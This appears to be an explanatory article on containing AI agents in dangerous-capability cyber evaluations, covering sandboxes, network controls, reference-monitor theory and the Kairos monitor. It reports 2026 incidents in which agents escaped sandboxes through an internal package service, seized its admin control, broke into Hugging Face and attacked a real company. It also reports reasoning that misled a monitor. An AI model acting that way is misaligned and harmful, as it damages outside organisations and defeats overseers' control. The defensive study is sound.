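# Enforced and declared constraints in tests of dangerous AI agent capabilities

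## How dangerous-capability tests of AI agents are set up

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, to decide what safeguards it needs, and outside evaluators run them too. Many of the tests now involve agents, which are AI models run in a loop with tools so that their outputs become actions, such as running commands. Because those commands could damage real computers, evaluators put the agent in an environment that is supposed to keep it away from real systems. Some of the limits on the agent are enforced, which means that a mechanism blocks the forbidden action whatever the agent decides. Others are only declared, which means that someone has stated them in a prompt, a contract or a published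 document, but nothing has been shown to stop the agent from crossing them.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, reserves the term "dangerous capability" for a skill that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". On that view, an evaluation has to compare what a given actor, such as a novice or a criminal group, can do with and without the model. In biology, no model removes the need for materials and laboratory work. Computer intrusion, however, happens entirely online, so an agent can attempt the whole operation during the test. Cyber evaluations therefore put the heaviest demands on containment.

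### The parts of one test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released an open-source framework called Inspect in May 2024. Inspect's users have to specify each part of a test, which makes the parts easy to see.

The model usually runs on its developer's servers, or on the evaluator's own machines if its weights are public. It takes in text and produces text, and it cannot run anything unaided. The harness is the software that gives the model its prompt and tools, carries out its actions and records them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) calls much the same thing scaffolding, and describes an agent as typically at least one generative model plus the scaffolding software that equips it with tools. A harness can also run an agent that somebody else built. AISI lists the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI among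 those that Inspect can run.

The prompt sets the agent's goal and may also state the scope, meaning the systems and actions the evaluator intends to permit. OpenAI (2026), in an account of outside tests of its models, described one prompt in which AISI told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, identified the networks in scope and listed several systems as out of scope.

Tools are functions that the model may call, such as a command line, a Python interpreter, a text editor or a web search. For example, the model might call the command-line tool to list the files in a folder. The harness receives the call as text, and the tool's code passes the command to the sandbox, the restricted computing environment where the agent's actions run. The sandbox returns the output, the harness adds it to the conversation, and the model generates its next step. This repeats until the agent submits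 an answer or reaches a limit on messages, tokens or time.

A tool's code runs in the harness, and only the work it explicitly sends to the sandbox runs there, according to *Sandboxing*, a chapter of AISI's Inspect manual. A web search tool sends nothing to the sandbox, so an evaluator can cut the sandbox off from the network and still leave the agent with a tool that reaches the internet. The same is true of tools that a model's provider runs on its own servers. *Isolation Levels*, the documentation for the testing platform of METR, an independent evaluator, advises users to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

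The target is whatever the agent has to attack. In a simple set-up in AISI's *Inspect AI* framework, the target is a second sandbox, which the manual names "victim", beside the one where the agent works. The grader, called a "scorer" in the framework's index of terms, marks the result by comparing the answer with a stored one or by asking another model to judge it. The logs record each message and tool call. Only they show how the agent succeeded, since the score shows just that it did. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, therefore places the recording system outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter it.

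Lu, a software engineering researcher at Australia's national science agency, also points out that testing an agent is very different from testing ordinary software. When a conventional program fails a test case, a human developer changes it and runs the test again. An agent can re-plan within a single run to get a better score, by trying another tool, looking somewhere else or writing a tool that it lacks. The harness gives it an outcome to reach and often leaves the method open. If the intended route is blocked, a way out of the environment may help the agent reach that outcome, even though nobody has asked it to escape.

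### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Most cyber evaluations use one of two formats. One is the capture-the-flag task, which evaluators borrowed from competitions for human security specialists. The evaluator hides a string of characters (the flag) on a machine with a security weakness, and the agent has to find the weakness, break in and read the string. A program can check whether the agent submitted the right string, so an evaluator can run hundreds of tasks without a person judging any of them.

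A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, modelled on a real organisation's systems. AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges and later built its own ranges. Ghanem (2025) explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that it made this change because capture-the-flag tasks lack realism, are fairly simple, and include little of the monitoring that a real intruder would have to avoid. AISI's ranges include various operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software.

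The formats overlap because a range often has a flag at the end. In the AISI test whose prompt OpenAI described, agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments in turn to retrieve the final flag. The exercise compared a new range with an older one, and AISI's *Incident Report* gives a total of 122 runs across seven models. In each run, an agent starts afresh and may work for many steps without a person watching, so rare behaviour has many chances to appear.

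### What a sandbox shares with its host

Every sandbox runs on a physical machine, called its host, and types of sandbox differ in how much of the host they share. The most important shared component is the kernel, the core of an operating system. To open a file or send data, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it.

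A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the machine, but its system calls go to the host's kernel. Containers start quickly and use few resources, and one host can run dozens. However, a flaw in the shared kernel can give an agent inside one container control over the host and all its other containers. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the host's hardware among several virtual machines. A micro virtual machine, or microVM, omits most of the simulated devices so that it starts fast enough for an evaluator to create one for each run. gVisor, which falls between containers and virtual machines, is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program on the host and answers the container's system calls itself.

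| Sandbox type | What answers the agent's system calls | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | Kernel and hardware |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute kernel running on the host | Hardware, and the host's kernel at one remove |
| MicroVM | Its own kernel | Hypervisor and hardware |
| Full virtual machine | Its own kernel | Hypervisor and hardware, with more simulated devices |

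METR has two isolation levels, "standard" and "strict". At standard, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container. At strict, the platform removes the container's special privileges, moves it to gVisor or a microVM, and refuses to start a run if it cannot apply these controls. In METR's microVMs, however, a browser's built-in sandbox fails and 32-bit programs do not run by default. None of the hardened sandboxes gives the agent access to a graphics processor, so an evaluator who needs one has to use an ordinary container for that part of the test.

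A sandbox and its host may share things other than a kernel. According to a University of Cambridge guide to sandboxes for coding agents, an agent in one kind of microVM can reach the project folder the user started it from, anything else the user brings in, and the outside network as far as the network policy allows. A separate kernel does not protect a folder or connection that the evaluator has deliberately given the agent.

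### Packages and the network

An evaluator could remove network access, and this works for some tests. Inspect does this by default when it writes the sandbox configuration. But a custom configuration replaces the entire default, and Docker, the container software Inspect uses, then allows outbound internet access unless the new file turns it off. AISI warns users to include that setting themselves.

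Human programmers and AI agents seldom write all their code from scratch. They install packages, ready-made pieces of software that public registries such as the Python Package Index distribute over the internet. An agent that analyses a file format or attacks an unfamiliar service may need a package that the testers did not think to install, and without network access it cannot download one. A low score may then reflect the missing package more than the model's ability.

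Evaluators have several ways to supply packages. METR's strict level lets an evaluator name the permitted hosts, such as the two that serve Python packages, and blocks the rest. Evaluators can also use a package proxy, a server inside their network that fetches packages from the public registries and keeps copies for later requests. The sandbox connects only to the proxy. OpenAI explained in a technical report on its research environment that it used internal servers of this kind to allow installation while reducing direct contact with the outside, and to make the service more reliable. For workloads that needed web pages, it could add a web cache, which passed on internet content under central controls. The strictness of the rules varied by workload.

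A proxy limits egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox, to requests to a single service. This requires a great deal of trust in that service, because unless someone has loaded it with packages in advance, the proxy needs the outside connection that the agent lacks.

Some evaluators go further and give agents full internet access. AISI did this in its range test so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's.

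### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

Developers usually release a model with misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs. They also train the model to refuse some requests. Both safeguards interfere with capability tests. If a filter stops the agent halfway through an intrusion, the evaluator learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past the filter. OpenAI (2026) said in its July statement on a cyber evaluation that it used models with reduced refusals and ran the test without production classifiers to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities". AISI switches classifiers off for the same reason.

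Lu contrasts production, where controls at several layers check permissions and block unsafe actions, with evaluations, where some of those controls are off by design and the outer boundary has to protect real systems without them. A sandbox weakness that would matter little with a model that refuses to attack anything matters much more with one that has instructions to attack and no filter to stop it.

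Evaluators have to choose how strong the containment should be before the test shows what a new model can do, so an environment that held last year's model may be too weak for this one. According to Lu, this problem is somewhat less severe because a control need not be as capable as the agent. A network rule can block connections to the public internet without analyzing the agent's plan, and checking a specific safety condition is often easier than solving the task.

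### Who controls which part

A developer that tests its own model controls the model, the classifiers, the prompt, the sandbox and the network. One example is OpenAI's use of ExploitGym, which evaluates whether models can discover and exploit software vulnerabilities. Outside parties don't have to agree to the set-up and might not see it.

Irregular, a security contractor that tests models for OpenAI and other developers, runs capture-the-flag evaluations in its own testing environment, while the developer supplies the model and decides whether to lower its safeguards. The agent's information about the environment comes mainly from the prompt, which may state, for instance, that the agent has no internet access.

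A government institute such as AISI has more independence. It designs its ranges, writes the prompts, sets the scope, decides on internet access, and tests several companies' models side by side. As a trusted partner, it can also disable the developers' classifiers, which ordinary customers cannot do. A developer's model may then run without its classifiers on a network that the developer did not build.

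In August 2026 OpenAI said that it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, how it assesses their requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects of them on isolation, monitoring and conditions for stopping a run. The developer has a stake in nearly all of these matters, but the tester operates the controls. Control can also be divided within one organisation. On METR's platform, the author of a task decides its network access at the standard level, and the person who configures the evaluation decides it at the strict level. If that person has allowed no access, a task that specifies network access does not start. If they have named certain hosts, their list replaces the task's own, and the task runs without access to any hosts they left out.

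### The Inspect sandboxing toolkit

AISI published its sandboxing toolkit, a set of additions to Inspect, in August 2025 because existing products did not suit its work. Some, for example, could run Python code safely but kept the agent from using the internet or a file system, and evaluators cannot easily predict which of these a task will require. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three plugins. One uses Docker Compose, which runs small groups of containers and is the easiest to start with. Another uses Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of containers, for more complex environments. The third uses Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines, and AISI intends it for high-risk evaluations. Other developers have since added more, and the current manual lists eight environment types, including "local", which provides no sandbox.

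In all of them, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so the agent's code is kept apart from the software that controls the test. AISI acknowledged that this separation might not last, since a future agent could try to attack Inspect's code through the data returned from the sandbox, and said it was considering defences.

The guidance that comes with the toolkit describes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to the underlying machine or damaging it, and network isolation controls what the model can reach over the network. An evaluator sets the level of each according to the risk of the particular test. A chemistry quiz needs no code execution, so limiting the model's tools provides most of the isolation required. An agent that attacks a simulated company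 needs a command line, so the test requires strong host and network isolation. AISI leaves the choice to a discussion between the senior person responsible for the evaluation and its technical lead. The guidance helps them choose a level of isolation, but choosing a level does not show that the finished environment provides it.

When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly worried that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. It was already testing whether agents could escape on purpose, and in March 2026 it published a benchmark for this, SandboxEscapeBench. An agent succeeds in such a test by getting out of its sandbox. Lu recommends a second, independently enforced boundary around the sandbox for such tests, so that the evaluator can watch an agent cross the inner boundary while the outer one still protects everyone else.

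In 2026, agents in several cyber evaluations, including tests run by OpenAI, Irregular and AISI, reached real systems outside the test. Evaluators had deliberately given some of these agents internet access, but others had access that nobody intended.

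## The reference monitor and its three criteria

Unintended access is an old problem in computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, partly because separate machines were expensive. Locks, guards and encrypted lines kept outsiders away, but they couldn't stop someone with a legitimate account from writing programs to read other people's secrets. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is an expert panel's report on how to build a system that would withstand this "malicious user".

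An agent with a command line is in a similar position because it can write and run its own programs. Anderson's solution limits what any program can do, so it applies equally to an agent that goes out of scope by mistake and to one that is searching for a way out.

### Subjects, objects and policy

A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every access to a computer's resources against a policy and blocks what the policy forbids. The policy specifies what each subject may do to each object. A subject is anything that can use the computer's resources, such as a person or a running program. An object is anything a subject can use, including files, devices, memory and other programs. Anderson drew the policy as a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and entries such as "read" or "write".

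The monitor enforces whatever policy it has. If someone gives a sandbox permission to connect to the wrong server, a perfect monitor will let that connection through every time.

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed among their design principles "complete mediation", which requires the system to check every access to every object. They applied this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as to normal operation. A sandbox that starts the agent a minute before loading its network rules breaks the principle during that minute, however strict the rules are. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since someone may have withdrawn the permission in the meantime.

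The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the constraint to hold. It includes the monitor, the machine the monitor runs on, and every program that can reach the objects without a check. Anderson reasoned that if the monitor has to exempt some programs, those programs become part of "the security apparatus" and must meet the same standards as the monitor.

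Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough for someone to verify.

### Always invoked

A monitor is always invoked if every route to the object goes through the check. Anderson's example of a failure was the HIS 635, a commercial computer running the GCOS III operating system. A simple hardware check kept a user's program within the memory limits held in a register. But programs had to ask the operating system to handle input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. As a result, a large share of the accesses never went through the check.

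An evaluator could make the same mistake with a sandbox that has two network connections. Suppose a firewall on a separate machine guards one of them. The agent cannot change the firewall, and the firewall has so few rules that an engineer can check them completely, but traffic on the other connection never passes through it.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found a failure of this kind when they tested three commercial coding agents. The permission checks were in individual tools, so an agent might still be able to write a file after the file-writing tool refused. The researchers also concluded that rules written in a prompt meet none of Anderson's criteria.

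### Tamperproof

A monitor is tamperproof if the program it confines cannot alter the check or the policy. Some computers of Anderson's time kept permissions in descriptors, which are short records of what a program may refer to and how. The hardware read a descriptor at each reference, so the check was simple and never skipped. Anderson considered these machines the most promising basis for an efficient monitor.

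One of them, the Burroughs 6700, left some descriptors where users' programs could reach them. Anderson (1972) observed in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that this made it very hard to be sure that a malicious programmer had not altered them. The hardware still compared the request with the permissions in the descriptor, but the program might have written those permissions for itself. A firewall has the same weakness if its list of permitted hosts is in a folder that the agent can edit.

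### Verifiable

A monitor is verifiable if it is small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct. In his second volume, Anderson equated being verifiable with being provable.

A defender of GCOS III might have replied that the operating system was itself the monitor, since users' programs could get past the hardware check only by going through it. The monitor would then have consisted of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered far too many for a complete analysis. (Attackers had also broken into GCOS III in several exercises, so it was not tamperproof either.)

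A cleaner example is a large commercial proxy that runs on its own machine and carries the sandbox's only connection. The agent has no access to its settings. The proxy may well block everything it should, but nobody can show that it does, because it has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. In practice, the other two criteria depend on this one. If an undiscovered flaw lets the agent take over the proxy, the proxy was never tamperproof, and its owner had no way of knowing.

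Testing alone does not solve the problem. The Air Force already used "tiger teams", groups of specialists who tried to break into a system, and every team that Anderson knew of had succeeded. He argued that if a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown, because the result depended so heavily on the team's skill. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured small designs for a related reason. In normal use, people do not try forbidden routes, so a mistake that opens one can go unnoticed for years.

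The best evidence that a real mechanism can meet the third criterion is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers have proved that its code follows its specification, and that the specification prevents programs from changing or learning one another's data without permission. Andronick (2022) reports in *The seL4 Verification Journey* that the proofs run to more than a million lines, all checked by machine. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced that the verification company Proofcraft had finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, which completed the security proofs for those chips.

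A proof about source code leaves the compiler, which translates the code for the processor, inside the trusted computing base. Heiser (2026) noted that the compiler seL4 uses has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably contains bugs. The seL4 project has therefore also proved, for some processors, that the compiled program matches the source. The proofs still rest on stated assumptions, and the seL4 Foundation acknowledges that they exclude leaks through timing. seL4 shows that a working system can be verified, but its proofs cover only the kernel. An evaluator who ran a sandbox on seL4 would still have to show that the network rules and the proxy were correct.

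### Trusted services and hidden channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot send the data to the program's owner. The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical, since almost any useful program has to call the operating system.

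He therefore proposed a rule he named transitivity. If a confined program calls another program, the second must be either trustworthy or confined as well. A package proxy with its own internet connection is not confined the way the agent is, so by this rule it must be trustworthy and belongs in the trusted computing base along with the monitor.

Lampson also showed that a program can leak information in many ways. It can leave data in storage that an outsider can read. It can encode a few bits in a legitimate output, such as the amount it bills for its services. It can also use what he termed a covert channel, which nobody designed for communication, such as its effect on how fast the computer runs. The operating system has to block all these channels, but Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. A less demanding option was to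 accept some leakage and limit its rate.

How much this matters to an evaluator depends on the threat. An agent cannot do much to a stranger's server by varying the load on its own machine, because an attack needs a connection that carries commands and replies. A slow leak matters more if the sandbox contains something short and valuable, such as a password.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

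Even a perfect monitor can enforce only some policies. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it follows a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

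Let Ψ be the set of all possible executions, finite and infinite, where an execution is a sequence of steps. Let Ψ⁻ be the finite ones, and let Π be the executions that a particular program can produce. A policy P is a condition that Π either satisfies or does not. For a monitor to enforce P, there must be a test p that it can apply to one execution at a time:

P(Π) ⇔ (∀σ ∈ Π) p(σ)

The program satisfies the policy exactly when each of its executions passes the test on its own. The test must also meet this condition:

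(∀τ ∈ Ψ⁻) (¬p(τ) ⇒ (∀σ ∈ Ψ) ¬p(τσ))

Here τσ means τ followed by σ. If a finite execution fails, every continuation of it fails too, so no later step can repair the violation. The monitor needs this because the program might stop at any moment, before the repair arrives. Finally, writing σ[..i] for the first i steps of σ:

(∀σ ∈ Ψ) (¬p(σ) ⇒ (∃i) ¬p(σ[..i]))

Every execution that fails does so after a finite number of steps, which gives the monitor a point at which to act. Policies that meet all these conditions are safety properties. The term is a technical one for rules that some particular bad thing never happens. If Γ is the set of acceptable executions, it is a safety property when

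σ ∉ Γ ⇒ (∃i) (∀τ ∈ Ψ) σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

If an execution violates a safety property, the violation occurs within some finite initial part of the execution, and nothing that follows can undo it. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. They cannot enforce all of them, however. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing.

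One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether a read has happened, and if one has, it stops the program at the next attempt to send. Schneider warned that the rule depends on how "send" is defined. A system may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the definition has to include them all.

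Three rules that an evaluator might want show where the limits fall.

The rule "No packet leaves this address range" is enforceable. An agent violates it at a definite step, when it tries to send a packet to an outside address, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. A network gate can read the destination and drop the packet. But the rule covers only packets from the sandbox, so a service inside the range may still contact the outside at the agent's request.

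A reference monitor has only one execution to examine, which is not enough to determine whether a secret leaks through timing. If an agent sends two permitted requests four seconds apart, whether the gap reveals a secret depends on how long the gap would have been with a different secret. The monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that excludes the leak along with much else. For example, blocking all outgoing traffic leaves an outsider no gaps to measure, but the agent also loses its network access. An operating system can limit timing leaks between programs on the same computer by clearing shared parts of the processor and waiting until a fixed time before it switches programs. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work towards proving that this protection is correct in seL4.

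"Deceive nobody" fails for another reason. Schneider's monitors need a test that a computer can apply to each step. A network gate handles addresses and bytes, while deception depends on what a message means, what is true and what the reader already believes. Schneider's theorem does not rule the policy out, because sending a lie may be a definite event that nothing can undo.

An evaluator could add a classifier that estimates how likely a message is to break the rule, but this would weaken the guarantee. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two messages that a classifier rates as 45% and 25% likely to contain sensitive information. A monitor that blocks only messages above 50% allows both, although the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 70%. The paper's method calculates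 an upper limit on the combined risk, but it assumes that an attacker cannot cause the classifier's errors. That assumption is hard to accept for this rule, because wording that deceives a reader may also cause the classifier to err.

### The scheme applied to an evaluation

In an evaluation, the subject is the agent and everything it can run, including its tools, the scripts it writes and any other agents it starts. If the monitor applied only to the tool calls the harness handles, a script could do things that don't appear in any tool call. The objects are all the systems the agent could reach, whether or not the evaluator thought of them. They include the target, the harness, the logs, the host, other customers' machines in the same data centre and the public internet.

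An access matrix cannot include a column for every computer on the internet. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems refuse access by default and list only what they permit. If the evaluator forgets to list an object, the agent cannot use it, and its failed attempts to do so reveal the omission. If the policy instead lists only what is forbidden, the agent can use any object the evaluator forgot, and nobody may notice.

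The policy for a simple cyber range might look like this:

| Subject | Target range | Package proxy | Logs | Public internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and everything it starts | Connect | Request packages | None | None |
| Package proxy | None | Not applicable | None | Fetch from two registries |
| Harness | Start and reset | None | Write | Contact the model's provider |

The agent's own row gives it no access to the internet, but the agent can send requests to the proxy, which does have access. The agent can therefore also do anything it can induce the proxy to do. This indirect route through a permitted service is a transitive path, and an evaluator who checks only the agent's row will miss it.

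Anderson stated that a monitor is only part of a secure system. He assumed that the system could reliably identify its users, that someone protected the machines and communication lines, and that the hardware worked. An evaluator has to make similar assumptions. For example, if the agent finds a password belonging to the harness, the monitor may apply the harness's permissions to the agent's requests.

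### Kairos, a reference monitor for agents

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference monitor for AI agents built on these principles and designed to counter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The agent runs in a microVM, and everything inside counts as a single untrusted unit: the model, its tools, its memory and any process it starts. The unit can affect the outside only through files, the network and the user's terminal. A tool call and a script written by the agent produce the same kinds of file operation and network request at the boundary, so the monitor does not need to distinguish between them.

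The design gives three guarantees, which hold whatever the agent does and however the monitor decides:

- Every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- If the monitor refuses an effect, nobody outside can ever observe it.

Kairos also assumes that the monitor covers every channel to the outside, that the model provider does not collude with the attacker, and that the host and the monitor are trustworthy and correct. The second assumption lets Kairos treat the connection to the provider as internal. Hempel and colleagues leave out escape from the microVM, covert channels, attacks on availability, and harm that the agent's written reply causes by itself.

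The assumption that there are no other channels implies that the monitor is always invoked, and the assumption that the host and monitor are correct includes much of what the other two criteria require. The guarantees follow logically from these assumptions, but an evaluator who installed Kairos would still have to establish that the assumptions hold on their own machines. Kairos also records traffic to the model's provider and lets it through, so the monitor does not decide whether to allow requests from any web search tool that the provider runs.

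Hempel and colleagues separate confinement, which makes every effect wait for a decision, from authorization, which is the decision itself. A written policy releases some effects, refuses others, and defers the rest to an "oracle", which can be a person but is by default another language model. Because the oracle can make mistakes and text it reads may manipulate it, they keep it out of the trusted computing base and let it decide only the deferred cases. While a decision is pending, Kairos can apply a file change to a temporary copy or hold back a network request, and the agent keeps working. A monitor that can suppress an action and carry it out later can enforce strictly more policies than one that can only allow or stop.

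On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% when the agent used GPT-4.1. The agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. When the researchers removed the oracle and refused every deferred effect, the agent completed only 42.7%, and security did not measurably improve. AgentDojo's tools are simulations with no real boundary around them, so the researchers connected the monitor through an adapter. The results therefore measure authorization, not whether the microVM confines anything. In separate measurements, the real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to produce its next step.

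Authorization is much easier in a cyber evaluation whose scope is a short list of addresses, because a fixed rule can decide every connection without an oracle. It becomes hard again if the evaluator allows general internet access, since the agent can use the same kind of connection to download a tool or attack a stranger's server.

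## What makes a constraint declared and what makes it enforced

An enforced constraint should hold even if the agent tries to break it, and even if the evaluators are mistaken about their own set-up.

Suppose an evaluator wants a sandbox to have no internet access. If the only safeguard is a sentence in the prompt, an agent that ignores it can go online. A network setting in the sandbox's configuration is better because it blocks the connection. But the evaluator may leave the setting out without realizing it, which can easily happen with a custom configuration in Inspect. If a firewall on a separate machine also blocks outside connections, the agent still can't go online.

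Some notation makes this more exact. Let e be the environment as it really is, let A(e) be all the sequences of actions that an agent could take in it, and let F be the set of forbidden outcomes. The constraint is enforced in e when

(∀a ∈ A(e)) outcome(e, a) ∉ F

This condition covers every sequence of actions, including those that no agent has tried. The evaluators also have to ask whether it holds in other environments that they could have built and mistaken for e. No constraint holds in all of them, because the evaluators could be wrong about the firewall too. But they can list the beliefs that the constraint depends on and check whether it would fail if just one of them were false.

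An agent's good behaviour does not show whether a constraint was declared, or whether it was enforced. If the agent never tries to connect to anything outside the sandbox, its record looks the same whether the sandbox is sealed or open.

The distinction also affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, objected to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", because the phrase shifts attention away from human failures. They wrote that the agents' instructions "carried no boundaries that the operators had reliably enforced". This is a little too sweeping, because according to OpenAI its network controls did block one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The agent then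 got out through an internal package service, where OpenAI had only assumed that the limit held.

### Five meanings of "no internet access"

When a developer reports that an agent had no internet access, the phrase could refer to any of five things.

| What exists | Example | Result if the agent tries to connect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Do not use the internet", in the prompt | Succeeds if there is a route |
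| Factual statement | "You have no internet access", in the prompt | Succeeds if there is a route |
| Intended configuration | A design with no outside route | Depends on whether someone built it correctly |
| Working block | A firewall that drops outside traffic | Fails |
| Block shown to work | The same firewall, with a record of test connections it dropped | Fails, and the evaluator has evidence of this |

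Unlike an instruction, a factual statement about the environment doesn't give the agent a rule, so an agent that finds a connection and uses it has broken no rule. A prompt can also give incomplete rules. The prompt in AISI's range test set out which systems were in scope but, as OpenAI noted, did not explain how the agents were allowed to use their internet access. AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

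Documents about isolation often describe the intended configuration. OpenAI's technical report, for example, sets out "the intended approach" of its research environment, which was to control the network boundary separately from the container. A reader cannot tell from this description whether the boundary worked on a given day.

A block may work even if no one has checked it. The usual check is a negative test, which attempts a forbidden action and passes only if the action is blocked. The result is evidence only for people who can see it. For someone who has only the developer's word that a firewall exists, the firewall is a declared constraint, even if it works well.

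### False statements about the environment

A false statement about the environment can be worse than saying nothing. If the prompt doesn't mention the internet, an agent that reaches a company's website may conclude that the company is real, which is a reason to be careful. But if the prompt falsely says that the agent has no internet access, the obvious explanation in a hacking exercise is that the evaluator built the website as a target.

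This would mislead even an unbiased reasoner. Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent with no information gives even odds that a server is real. It then sees evidence that is 20 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation, which raises the odds to 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. If the agent trusts the prompt enough to start with odds of 1 to 99, the same evidence raises them only to 20 to 99, or about 17%.

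In several tests in 2026, prompts stated that models had no internet access when they did. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described three such cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It attributed much of the models' behaviour to this false belief and suggested that a true statement might have changed what they did.

Anthropic revised that account in September after more experiments. One of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. When researchers showed the same tool outputs, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing with its task. But the copies saw none of the earlier context, including the false statement, so the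 comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from bias and how much from the prompt.

The researchers also edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points. When they added clues that a server was real, such as certificate details, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might be real but went ahead about as often as before. When they added a line stating outright that the server was a live host on the public internet, it never continued by its original route, although in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

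Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the company's site was reachable and the name matched. When researchers re-ran the model without changes, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time, and evidence that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner prohibiting access reduced the figure to about 23%, nearly all of it reading pages or data, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. This model already knew the company was real but lacked a rule against acting on its system.

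Accurate information alone is not enough to stop agents from acting against real people and organisations. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, and some of them still did so.

An evaluator who writes "You have no internet access" usually believes it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which had built the tests, knew about the open connection. The statement reflects what the evaluator believes about the configuration, so it is false when the configuration is wrong. An instruction such as "If you find that you can reach the internet, stop and report it" would still be useful then.

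Anthropic tried something similar with an internal research model whose target had shut down during a test. The new instructions let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When researchers re-ran the model from the point where it discovered the failure, it gave up within four turns every time. When they re-ran it from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

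### Prevention and detection

A block stops an action before it affects anything outside. An alarm alerts someone that the action has happened or is under way, and whether the limit holds then depends on what that person does.

In its technical report, OpenAI recommends several independent controls each for prevention, detection and mitigation. In one incident at OpenAI, detection worked but prevention and mitigation did not. On June 27, 2026, before the intrusion at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual scanning inside the research network. They traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation that were misusing the internal package service, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The activity continued until the service failed on July 4. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

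AISI responded much faster when its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on July 28, stopping all the runs and isolating the machines within about an hour. But agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since July 25. AISI acknowledged that it had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran and had relied on general security monitoring, which found the activity after the fact.

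A monitor can prevent an action if it examines the action first and can refuse it. Anthropic tested one such monitor, the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode, on transcripts of its own incidents. The classifier checks most proposed actions before they run. It would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's.

An offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had described everything as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted.

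Both monitors are language models that can misjudge an action, so even the one that can block actions will let some forbidden ones through. Anthropic reports that its newer blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but it built them after the incidents, so their success on those transcripts is weak evidence that they would catch behaviour nobody has seen yet.

### An audit of coding agents

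Li and colleagues studied this distinction by taking 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, such as memory limits, file protections and audit logs, and looking for the counterpart of each in current AI agents. Their evidence came from product documentation, source code, research papers and their own experiments.

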